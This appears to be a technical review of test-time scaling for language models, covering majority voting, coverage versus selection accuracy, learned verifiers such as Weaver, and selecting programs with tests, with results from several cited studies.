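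### What correlated errors mean here

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently, and repeated samples on one problem come very close to meeting that assumption. Dependence between samples is therefore unlikely to explain the ceiling. Bay and Yearick compared five runs of the 1-billion-parameter model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between runs. The correlation due to the run was about 0.0007.

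A model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so successes and failures cluster by question. Bay and Yearick put the correlation in correctness between two samples on the same problem at 0.4 to 0.6. Iyengar shows how much this clustering reduces coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96 percent of them. Actual coverage is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

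Including a second model in the vote may not add much independence. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. This suggests that the models tend to fail on the same problems, but it doesn't measure whether they give the same wrong answers, so a mixed vote could still help if their errors differ.

Clustering also limits how precisely repeated sampling can measure a benchmark score. If samples on the same problem have correlation ρ, n of them carry as much information about the average as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples, which never exceeds 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimate ρ at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, so 10,000 samples per problem carry about as much information as two independent ones, and a more precise score requires more problems.

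### Gains by type of task in the original experiments

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested voting on arithmetic and commonsense questions, comparing the vote over 40 samples per question with a single answer at temperature zero. The models are long out of date, but the experiments applied the same method to different kinds of answer. These are some of the results for PaLM with 540 billion parameters.

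| Test | Form of answer | One answer | Vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word problems | Number | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 |
| SVAMP, word problems | Number | 79.0% | 86.6% | 7.6 |
| MultiArith, word problems | Number | 94.7% | 99.3% | 4.6 |
| AQuA, algebra | Multiple choice | 35.8% | 48.3% | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | Multiple choice | 85.2% | 88.7% | 3.5 |
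| StrategyQA, general knowledge | Yes or no | 75.3% | 81.6% | 6.3 |

PaLM gained an average of 8.7 points on the six arithmetic tests and about 3 on the four commonsense tests. Four of the five models that Wang and colleagues tried gained more on arithmetic than on common sense. The exception was UL2, the smallest model at 20 billion parameters, which gained 4.8 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on common sense.

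Part of the difference comes from the starting scores. PaLM already scored 95 percent on the easier part of ARC, so voting could add at most five points there. SVAMP and CommonsenseQA allow a fairer comparison because PaLM began at 79.0 percent on both. Voting added 7.6 points on SVAMP, where the answer is a free number, and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA, where the model chooses among options. This is consistent with errors scattering more over numbers, although the two tests also differ in subject matter.

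AQuA shows that voting can still improve scores a lot on multiple-choice questions. Voting also did well on several tests that ask whether one statement follows from another and allow two or three answers. On the first round of one of these, ANLI, it raised PaLM's score from 68.8 to 78.5 percent. With two options, the correct answer needs a probability above one half to win the vote, whereas with many it might win with 0.2. A model that is usually right meets either threshold, so voting can help on yes-or-no questions too.

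The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on MATH and found that voting over eight samples scored 38.0 percent. That was 4.8 points above the model's score at temperature zero (33.2 percent) and 11.7 points above the score of a randomly chosen sample (26.3 percent). Wang and colleagues used temperature zero, the more demanding baseline.

### Counting votes when no two answers match

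For free text, researchers have tried to recover something like a vote by having a model judge agreement, by counting shared words, or by grouping answers with similar meanings. (Combining several drafts into a new text is a different approach, because a vote can only return a draft that already exists.)

Chen and colleagues' universal self-consistency has the model pick the sample that agrees best with the rest. With eight samples, it scored within a point of ordinary voting on both GSM8K and MATH, without a program to extract the final answers. It also helped where ordinary voting was impossible. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of answers rated truthful from 62.1 to 67.7 percent for a large PaLM 2 model and from 79.8 to 82.5 percent for GPT-3.5. For summaries of government reports, it added 1.4 points on ROUGE-1, a 100-point measure of how many words a summary shares with one written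 by an expert.

More samples did not always help. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, and summaries of television episodes stopped improving after five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handles long prompts poorly and counts imperfectly. When they asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE-1 on government reports rose by a further 2.2 points, more than choosing by consistency had added. Consistency may be the wrong property to look for in a summary, although a more detailed text also has more chances to match the expert's words.

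*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) measures agreement between samples without calling a model. It compares every pair of samples by the words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences they share. It then treats the samples as a network, with stronger links between more similar texts, and splits the network where the links are weakest. It keeps the larger part and repeats until no clean split remains, then returns the sample with the strongest links to the rest of its group. If links existed only between identical answers, the largest group would contain the answer that wins an ordinary vote.

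With 16 samples from a Llama model, ModeX raised accuracy on MATH-500 problems from 38.8 to 49.3 percent and ROUGE-1 on news summaries from 34.0 to 35.8. On a set of short programming tasks, it raised a Qwen model's score from 69.9 to 75.6 percent. The mathematics comparison leaves out ordinary voting on final answers, so it doesn't show whether comparing whole solutions is better or worse than comparing only their final answers. On the summaries, ModeX and ROUGE both rely on shared words, so ModeX may partly be selecting typical wording that raises ROUGE scores. Choi and Li acknowledge that ModeX can reject a good paraphrase because it uses different words, and that it will reinforce any error the samples share.

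### One study of mathematics and free text together

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, ran the same voting procedure on questions that differ in how easy their answers are to check. The 250 prompts were 120 open-ended requests, such as brainstorming and creative writing, 80 questions whose known answers take prose to express, and 50 problems from MATH-500. They drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

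Semantic cluster voting converts each answer into an embedding, groups nearby embeddings, and returns the answer in the largest group that is closest on average to the others in that group. For mathematics, it compares only the final answers and returns the most common one, which gave the same score as an ordinary vote. A program graded the mathematics against an answer key. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored the prose from 1 to 10 after selection.

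| Model | Math, one sample | Math, best vote | Open-ended, one sample | Open-ended, best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

These scores are averages over two runs. Voting added 10 to 29 points in mathematics and at most 0.30 points on open-ended text. On questions with prose answers, Ahmed and Elafifi could not distinguish voting from a single sample for the Qwen model, which they studied most closely.

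The table somewhat overstates the gain from voting because it reports the best score among the six sample sizes tested. Fifty problems are also too few for a precise estimate, however many samples are drawn for each. In a larger run on 200 problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 59 to 67.5 percent with 32 samples per problem. That gain of 8.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 13) is well below the 15 points in the table. Eight samples were enough to gain 7 of the 8.5 points, so the improvement levelled off early.

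On open-ended text, the Qwen model's gain was distinguishable from zero only at 64 samples, where it was 0.24 points. Universal self-consistency did better with eight samples, adding 0.33 points, but its advantage was gone by 64. It never improved the Qwen model's score in mathematics, and lowered it by 12 points on the 50 problems when choosing among 16 samples. Chen and colleagues had good results in mathematics with much larger models, so a 3-billion-parameter model may be bad at choosing among its own samples.

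#### Why voting added so little to free text

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the result to the samples being too alike. For the typical open-ended prompt, 97 percent of the Qwen model's answers fell into one cluster. Asked whether to buy a horse, the model began all 64 answers the same way and varied only the considerations it listed. If nearly every sample belongs to the winning cluster, the vote returns a typical sample, which is about as good as a random one. Dropping the clusters and returning the answer closest to all the others made no measurable difference.

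They attribute this similarity to instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to respond to requests. For the version of the Qwen model without that training, the largest cluster held 38 percent of the answers. A 7-billion-parameter version with the training gave answers as uniform as the smaller one's, though they checked only 20 prompts.

The contrast between 97 and 38 percent is probably exaggerated. Ahmed and Elafifi describe both figures as medians from eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97 percent. That figure matches 62 out of 64, while 38 percent matches three out of eight. In a separate test on 40 prompts, with eight samples from each model, the medians were 100 and 75 percent. This gap is much smaller but still supports the explanation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from instruction tuning itself, because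 the tuned model is better at the task as well as more uniform.

To get more varied samples, Ahmed and Elafifi raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5. This lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81 points, and voting added back only 0.17, which was not distinguishable from zero, so the voted answer scored 0.64 points below a single answer at 1.0. Voting over the untuned model's more varied answers raised its score from 5.53 to 6.20, but one answer from the tuned model scored 7.75. Ahmed and Elafifi did not test other ways of increasing variety, such as changing the prompt.

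#### How far the result reaches

Answers in a single cluster may still differ in quality. The clustering compares whole responses, so two answers with the same structure but different advice can count as the same. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore describe their figures as an upper limit on how similar the content is. Of the 64 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored only those that some method had selected, so the study doesn't show how much better the best one was. A selector that can identify quality, such as a good reward model, might find a better answer than voting does.

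The judge is another source of uncertainty. Two of the researchers scored 100 answers without seeing the judge's ratings, and their average ranking correlated at 0.79 with the judge's. Their scores were about 1.6 points lower on average. The sample covered the full range of quality, but most of the answers a vote has to choose between are nearly alike, and the judge may be less reliable on those.

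Percentage points of accuracy and points on a ten-point scale are different units, but dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores allows a rough comparison. For the Qwen model, the 8.5-point gain in mathematics is about 0.17 standard deviations, and the 0.24-point gain on open-ended text is about 0.10. For the Llama model, the gains are about 0.7 and 0.12. The mathematics gain is larger for both models, by a factor of less than two for Qwen and nearly six for Llama. Neither comparison can be restated in training compute, because Ahmed and Elafifi did not score the quality of their 7-billion-parameter model's answers.

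## Answer keys, learned verifiers and the correct samples they miss

Voting can't return a correct answer that comes up less often than a wrong one, but a verifier can if it scores the correct solution above the rest. How often it does so depends on how well it can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without an answer key.

Math word problems and multiple-choice questions about contract law are both easy to grade against an answer key. A deployed system has no key for either, so its verifier can only estimate whether an answer is correct.

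The key still helps indirectly by making it easy to label training data for a verifier, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues. But the same method works in any subject with many questions that have known short answers.

### Coverage and conversion

A system submits a correct answer only if it generates one and then selects it. So

final accuracy = coverage × conversion,

where conversion is the share of covered tasks on which the system submits a correct sample.

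Suppose a model draws 10 samples for each of 200 word problems. At least one sample is correct on 160 of them, so coverage is 80 percent. The selector submits a correct sample on 100 of those 160, so conversion is 62.5 percent and final accuracy is 50 percent. Now suppose the model draws 100 samples per problem, and coverage rises to 180 problems, or 90 percent. On most of the 20 newly covered problems, only one or two samples in a hundred are correct, and the selector submits a correct sample on only four, bringing its total to 104. Conversion falls to 58 percent, and the ten-point rise in coverage raises final accuracy by only two points, to 52 percent.

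A high conversion rate can be misleading, because even a random choice is often right on easy problems. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, therefore measure how much of the gap between one sample and coverage a selector closes:

recovery = (final accuracy − accuracy of one sample) / (coverage − accuracy of one sample).

They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. One attempt solved 67.0 percent of the tasks, at least one of eight attempts solved 79.0 percent, and the attempt their selector picked was correct on 76.4 percent. Conversion, the share of solvable tasks on which the selector picked a correct attempt, was therefore 97 percent, but picking at random would have given about 85 percent. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over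 random picking that the selector achieved, was 78 percent.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues showed how far accuracy can fall below coverage on word problems. They drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, using Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They calculated coverage with the answer key, then tried three ways to select an answer without it: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model that ranked highly on a public leaderboard for reasoning, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

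Coverage eventually exceeded 95 percent on both benchmarks, while all three selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples. For the smaller model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. Over that range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 percent accuracy, so the share of covered problems it answered correctly fell from 49 to 42 percent. Compared with a single sample, which is right about 27 percent of the time on these problems, selection gained about 14 points and coverage about 71, so the coverage gain overstates the benefit to users about fivefold.

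The extra samples helped so little because correct solutions are rare on the problems they newly cover. A vote won't select those solutions, and a reward model could do so only by scoring them above thousands of wrong ones. The same difficulty arose with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier beyond about 400 samples.

Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller model had reached the listed answer, and found valid reasoning in 96. Even on problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions. Three of the other four came from a single problem whose answer key was wrong, where the model had reached the same wrong number. The rare correct answers on GSM8K were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, and a better verifier could have used the reasoning to identify them.

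Luck probably plays a larger part with weaker models. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, answers 0.27 percent of the MATH problems correctly on one try, but covers 57 percent of them in 10,000 tries. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Such short answers make voting possible, but they also make coverage easier to inflate, because a model can get a good number of them right by guessing often enough. A program that passes its tests is much harder to produce by chance, and no Pythia model solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that this was because Pythia's training data contained less code, so the difference between math and programming may not be due only to how easy the answers are to guess.

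Coverage c also tends to rise smoothly, often following the curve c ≈ exp(akᵇ), where k is the number of samples and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For word problems, a point on that curve is not a sound estimate of the gain from a deployed system, though the smooth fit makes it tempting to extrapolate future scores.

### Combining weak verifiers

Those results used a single reward model from 2024, and selection has improved since. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 verifiers in a system called Weaver. Some are reward models, and others are general language models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct.

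Simply averaging the scores works badly because verifiers vary so much in quality. On some tasks, the best verifier's success rate was 37.5 points above the worst's. A plain average of ten top-ranked reward models did worse than taking the model's first answer on both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. Giving better verifiers more weight raised accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues needed the answer key to set those weights. Weaver estimates them with very few labels, in four steps:

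1. Convert every verifier's scores into votes to accept or reject, and drop the verifiers that carry too little information.
2. Count how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answers.
3. Find the acceptance rates, for correct and for wrong answers, that would best reproduce those counts. This requires the overall share of correct samples, which Weaver estimates from a labelled 1 percent of the questions, often only five to ten.
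4. Use Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each answer into a probability that it is correct, and return the answer with the highest probability.

For example, suppose that 30 percent of answers are correct. Verifier A accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and verifier B accepts 70 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If both accept an answer, the odds that it is correct are 3/7 × 80/40 × 70/20 = 3, or a probability of 75 percent. If A accepts it and B rejects it, the probability is 24 percent.

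The calculation assumes the verifiers make their errors independently, so that agreement beyond chance is a sign of accuracy, but their errors are often related. Reward models tend to favor longer answers, for instance, and two verifiers with that bias would agree often and so look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

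The results below are for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 100 samples per question. MMLU College and MMLU-Pro are exams covering many subjects. The last column shows what share of the gap between single-sample accuracy and coverage Weaver closed.

| Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Top-ranked reward model | Weaver | Coverage | Recovery by Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 78.2% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 75% |
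| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 49.7% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 77% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92% |

Voting closed only 11 to 24 percent of the gap. Weaver added 15 points in mathematics and 29 on the science questions, so mathematics was not unusually favorable. The single reward model was least useful in mathematics, where it barely improved on the first answer. With an 8-billion-parameter model and verifiers no larger, Weaver beat voting by 11 points on mathematics, 17 on GPQA, 13 on MMLU College and 11 on MMLU-Pro.

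However, all four benchmarks have short answers, and the three outside mathematics are multiple-choice exams. The results therefore compare mathematics with other subjects, but don't show what happens when the form of the answer changes.

Weaver's scores may depend partly on answers that a deployed system wouldn't have. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe sorting questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect samples and fitting a separate version of Weaver to each group. Calculating that ratio directly requires an answer key, so any part of the gain that relies on the key would disappear in deployment.

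The extra accuracy also requires a lot of computation, about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) to run all the verifiers on the 100 answers to one question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier of 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores, which cut the total to about 1 exaFLOP, nearly all of it apparently used to generate the answers. The small verifier kept more than 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy. But they trained it on 80 percent of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so it might do worse on other kinds of questions.

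Even Weaver has trouble when correct answers are very rare. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report this for AIMO 2024, a set of difficult competition problems. Drawing more samples helped there because it gave Weaver more correct solutions to choose from.

### Verifiers in law, biology and philosophy

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained verifiers on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subject areas, including law, biology, philosophy and mathematics. They compared four designs, which differed in whether the verifier judged a solution as a whole or step by step, and whether it output a score directly or wrote a critique first. The design that judged whole solutions and wrote critiques performed best overall and improved results in every subject.

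The table shows its accuracy in choosing among 16 samples from each of five generators.

| Generator | One sample | Vote | Best verifier | Coverage | Recovery by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 83.8% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 84.2% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.3% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.4% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 59% |
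| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.9% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 90.2% | 42% |

The verifier beat voting every time but still missed many questions for which at least one sample was correct. Coverage is a strange target on a multiple-choice exam, though, because guessing can produce the right letter. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 16 blind guesses would include the right letter 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent, of the time. Gemma's coverage is lower than that, and three of the other models are only slightly above it. The models' answers do reflect some knowledge of the questions, but the models repeat their mistakes and so try fewer letters than a guesser would. On GPQA, which has four options, a hundred guesses would cover almost every question, while the Llama model in the Weaver experiment covered 81 percent. To pick out a correct letter that was chosen by luck, a verifier would have to be able to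 answer the question itself.

Some of the verifier's gain may come from consulting a model more capable than the generator. The verifier has 14 billion parameters, more than four of the five generators have, and it learned from critiques written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its lead over voting was 17 points for the smallest generator and 4 for the largest, which fits this explanation, although the lead didn't shrink steadily in between. Anyone converting such a gain into training compute should also count the compute that went into the verifier.

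#### Would a verifier trained on mathematics work?

Lee and colleagues did not test how a verifier trained only on mathematics performs in law or philosophy. They cite earlier work by Zeng and colleagues, who found that training a step-by-step verifier on many subjects improves selection across them. Lee and colleagues' own experiments give some indirect evidence.

In one, they trained a separate verifier on each subject and compared it with the verifier trained on all 14. Verifiers that output a score directly did much worse when trained on only one subject, even though they were tested on that subject. Those that wrote critiques lost little, and in some subjects improved. Part of the loss may reflect a shortage of examples, because an answer key makes solutions easy to label but doesn't supply more questions. Mathematics and law each had 500 training questions, but philosophy had 199 and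 history only 81.

In another experiment, they applied the verifiers trained on all 14 subjects to separate exams in science, medicine and law. The critique-writing verifiers again did better than the direct scorers on the medical and legal exams, which they tested with only two generators because the other three performed too badly. So a verifier trained on many subjects can work on a new exam, particularly if it writes out its reasons. It remains unclear how much worse it would do if trained on mathematics alone.

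In Lee and colleagues' mathematics tests, direct scorers that checked each step beat those that judged the whole solution, as earlier studies had found. That advantage did not carry over to MMLU-Pro, where the two kinds of direct scorer did equally well and, among verifiers that wrote critiques, the step-by-step version was clearly worse.

They trace this to the length of solutions and the quality of the training labels. A verifier that rejects a solution for one bad step has more chances to be wrong on longer solutions. If it wrongly rejects a sound step 2 percent of the time, independently, it accepts a sound solution 90 percent of the time with five steps but only 55 percent with thirty. It also tends to reject solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions that people have checked step by step, 15 percent of the solutions contained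 a wrong step but reached the right answer.

The labels differ because people marked the individual steps in the mathematics training data, while a language model marked those in MMLU-Pro. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the human labels, the direct step-by-step scorer got much worse. Mathematics seems to have an advantage because researchers have already paid for careful step labels that would cost more in law or medicine. But that advantage matters less if a verifier that needs only final answers does as well or better.

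### Room for improvement in mathematics, planning and spatial tasks

Better selection can't help much if repeated attempts rarely produce a better answer. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) measured how often they do by running nine models on eight benchmarks, usually five times each. They compared the average score with their "best-of-n" score, which this report calls coverage. It assumes a perfect verifier, and no deployed system had achieved it.

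The gap between the two varied by task, but it was not largest in mathematics. Most models gained 15 to 25 points on mazes described in text, where they had to count turns or locate the exit relative to the start. Most gained 10 to 15 points on 3SAT, a logic puzzle, and on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Two of the strongest models, o1 and DeepSeek R1, had little left to gain on finding a meeting time that satisfied everyone's constraints. Every model improved with five attempts at the 2025 AIME math competition, and GPT-4o's coverage kept rising by a similar amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

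The maze questions are multiple choice, so lucky guesses may account for some of the larger gain on them. Even so, the gain is small for models that mostly scored between 40 and 50 percent. If a model had a 40 percent chance on every question, five tries would add 52 points. As on MATH, however, the models got many questions right every time or wrong every time. The gain from extra tries therefore depends on how many questions a particular model gets right only some of the time, and that number can change as models improve.

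#### Checking an answer and choosing the better one

Balachandran and colleagues chose 3SAT and the traveling salesman problem partly because their solutions differ in how easy they are to check. In 3SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, and a program can check its answer almost instantly. In the traveling salesman problem, proving that a route is the shortest possible is as hard as finding it. They suggest that this difference is why reasoning models did better on 3SAT. O3-mini scored 96 percent on 3SAT and 56 percent on the traveling salesman problem.

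The difference nearly disappears, though, when choosing among finished samples. A program can add up the length of each valid route and keep the shortest. If any of the sampled routes is the best one possible, the program will return it, so conversion is 100 percent even without proof that the route is optimal. The system still lacks a way to determine when to stop sampling. The premise that selection needs fast checking is therefore too strong, because ranking the candidates quickly is enough.

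Word problems offer no such ranking, because no one can tell whether 6 is a better answer than 5 without redoing the arithmetic. Some planning problems can therefore gain more from repeated sampling than word problems do. When Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o more attempts at a set of easier routes, its score rose from 42 to 95 percent. Some of those attempts included feedback based on the known solution, but a deployed system could keep whatever part of the gain came from independent sampling. On harder routes, up to 256 attempts made no significant difference, because GPT-4o hardly ever produced the best route.

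When no formula can rank the candidates, the result depends on what information the selector has. Sunkaraneni and colleagues use language models first as critics that reject bad candidates, then as judges that compare the remaining ones in pairs. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer. This method recovered 85 percent of the gap on the harder MATH problems, 77 percent on GSM-Plus (a variant of GSM8K) and 78 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so mathematics again had no clear lead over code.

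The same approach did much worse on another set of software patches, from the model Qwen3.6-27B, until the judge could see more of the surrounding code. At first, the judge preferred a correct patch to an incorrect one about 54 percent of the time, and the selector recovered 24 percent of the gap. Showing the judge more code raised those figures to 59 and 40 percent on the same patches.

In theory, repeated comparisons can make up for a weak judge. If the judge is right with probability 1/2 + σ, and each comparison is independent, a majority of r comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). Guaranteeing 95 percent accuracy on a pair would take about 185 comparisons at σ = 0.09 and about 940 at σ = 0.04. But the formula requires the judge to be better than chance on every pair, and 59 percent is only an average. Repeatedly asking the same model about the same pair converges on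 its usual verdict, just as voting converges on a model's most common answer. If that verdict is wrong, the selector needs new evidence about the patches, such as the surrounding code or the result of running a test.

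## Code when tests are missing or incomplete

A program with a thorough test suite is easier to check than the answer to a word problem. Without tests, code loses that advantage, and an ordinary majority vote across sampled programs can't replace them, because two correct programs rarely have identical text.

Even when tests exist, they can miss errors. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution did this but also converted every number to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. It passed all the benchmark's tests because they contained only whole numbers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the mistake by running the solution on HumanEval+, which adds many tests to the benchmark.

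### Hidden tests as an answer key

Brown and colleagues treat code as a domain where a computer can verify every sample, so higher coverage means higher performance. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software, another model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250.

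But the tests that decide whether an attempt succeeded come with the benchmark, and a programmer with a new problem doesn't usually have them. Coverage therefore overstates what a user would get, as it does for word problems graded with an answer key. With code, though, a programmer can often supply a partial replacement for the tests, such as a few example inputs with their correct outputs.

The same experiments give some evidence that word problems favor repeated sampling for a reason unrelated to checking. With the same inference compute, many samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model always covered more of GSM8K and MATH than fewer samples from the 70-billion-parameter model. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always covered more. Selection was perfect in both cases, so the difference must come from how often the small model can write a correct solution.

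### Selecting programs by what they do

Suppose a model has written five programs for the exercise about positive numbers, and the only example in the task description is that the list [−1, 4, 5] should produce [4, 5].

| Program | Example: [−1, 4, 5] | Extra input: [2.5, −3] | Extra input: [0, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | [4, 5] | [2.5] | [7] |
| B, correct but written differently | [4, 5] | [2.5] | [7] |
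| C, rounds down | [4, 5] | [2] | [7] |
| D, keeps zero | [4, 5] | [2.5] | [0, 7] |
| E, keeps the negative numbers | [−1] | [−3] | [ ] |

AlphaCode first discards every program that fails the examples in the task description, which here removes E. The other four pass, so the example can't distinguish between them.

AlphaCode then groups the remaining programs by their outputs on extra, model-written inputs. A and B agree on both inputs, while C and D each match no other program, so a system with one submission would choose A or B. Like a vote over final answers, this method fails when a mistake is common. If three of the samples had kept zero, the system would have chosen one of them. The method also depends on the inputs, because a list such as [3, −2] would have left all four programs in one group.

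A model can also write the expected outputs, which turns the extra inputs into tests. These tests may be wrong, so CodeT, a system from 2022, looks for programs and tests that agree with each other. Say the model writes three tests: [2.5, −3] should give [2.5], [0, 7] should give [7], and, mistakenly, [0, 7] should give [0, 7]. Programs that pass the same tests form a group, and a simple score for the group is the number of programs times the number of tests they pass. A and B pass two tests and score 4, D passes two and scores 2, and C passes one and scores 1. A and B score highest despite the mistaken test because only D shares the mistake. But a model that misreads "positive" as including zero may write both its programs and its tests that way, and they will then agree on the wrong behavior.

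It is less clear how selecting programs with model-written tests compares with selecting them with human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests and left the question open. They point out that model-written tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones, and that a weak model might write weaker tests, which would put it at a further disadvantage.

The remaining substitute for tests is a language model that reads each program and judges whether it is correct. Iyengar analyzed such a judge on patches for real software. Using it to screen a single attempt lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it rejected correct patches when there was no second attempt to fall back on. With more attempts, a strict judge became useful because other correct patches could replace the ones it rejected.

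### The limit that false acceptances set

A system with an imperfect check can keep sampling until a program passes, and then submit it. Let p be the share of samples that are correct, t the rate at which the verifier accepts correct programs, and f its false-positive rate, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Each draw has three possible outcomes:

- The program is correct and passes, with probability pt.
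- The program is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The program fails, and the system draws again.

A failed draw changes nothing about the next one. The accuracy of the submitted program is therefore the correct share of all the programs that pass:

accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. If one sample in ten is correct and the verifier accepts 90 percent of correct programs and 10 percent of wrong ones, then pt and (1 − p)f are both 0.09, so accuracy is 50 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 percent raises accuracy to about 91 percent.

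Iyengar proves the corresponding result for a fixed number of programs. If the system generates N programs, picks one at random from those that pass, and fails if none pass, its accuracy is the limit above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the chance that any one program passes. These are the values for the same example.

| Draws | Coverage | Accuracy with f = 0.1 | Accuracy with f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
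| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 59% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 87% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 91% |

With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the system achieves nearly all of its gain after 30 samples, even though coverage suggests that it could solve every problem. With few samples, a slightly imperfect verifier works almost as well as a perfect one, so an experiment with ten samples per problem may not reveal the limit.

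The ratio of t to f determines how much the verifier helps. In the example, the odds that a sample is correct start at 1 to 9. A verifier that accepts correct programs nine times as often as wrong ones makes the odds even, and reaching 99 percent accuracy would take a ratio of about 890. The starting odds matter just as much. Additional samples are supposed to solve problems where correct samples are rare. When only one sample in a thousand is correct, even the verifier with a false-positive rate of 1 percent yields an accuracy of 8 percent.

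The limit applies to a system that submits the first program to pass, or a random one of those that pass. A system can do better by grouping the passing programs by behavior and submitting one from the largest group, provided that the wrong programs fail in different ways. If the verifier gives scores, a system can also do better by submitting the highest-scoring program. Its accuracy then tends toward the share of correct programs among those with the top scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all that pass.

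Asking a judge for several verdicts on each answer is a less dependable way around the limit. According to Iyengar's analysis, taking a majority vote over those verdicts lowers the limit exactly when it raises f by a larger factor than t. He tested this on answers to MATH-500 and GPQA (the set of hard science questions), with verdicts from eight language models. In mathematics, going from one verdict to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, and final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra checking helped more on the science questions, where nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points of accuracy with 64 samples.

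### Weaker models and the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues asked whether a weak model with unlimited attempts can match a strong model with one. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a similar set of simple exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong for weaker models. For several models, the passing programs were less accurate than GPT-4o was on a single attempt. Resampling can't raise a model's accuracy above that of its passing programs, so no number of samples would let those models catch up. This puts a ceiling on the compute-equivalent gain. If the researchers had also used the original tests to grade the programs, they would have counted every passing program as correct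 and missed the gap.

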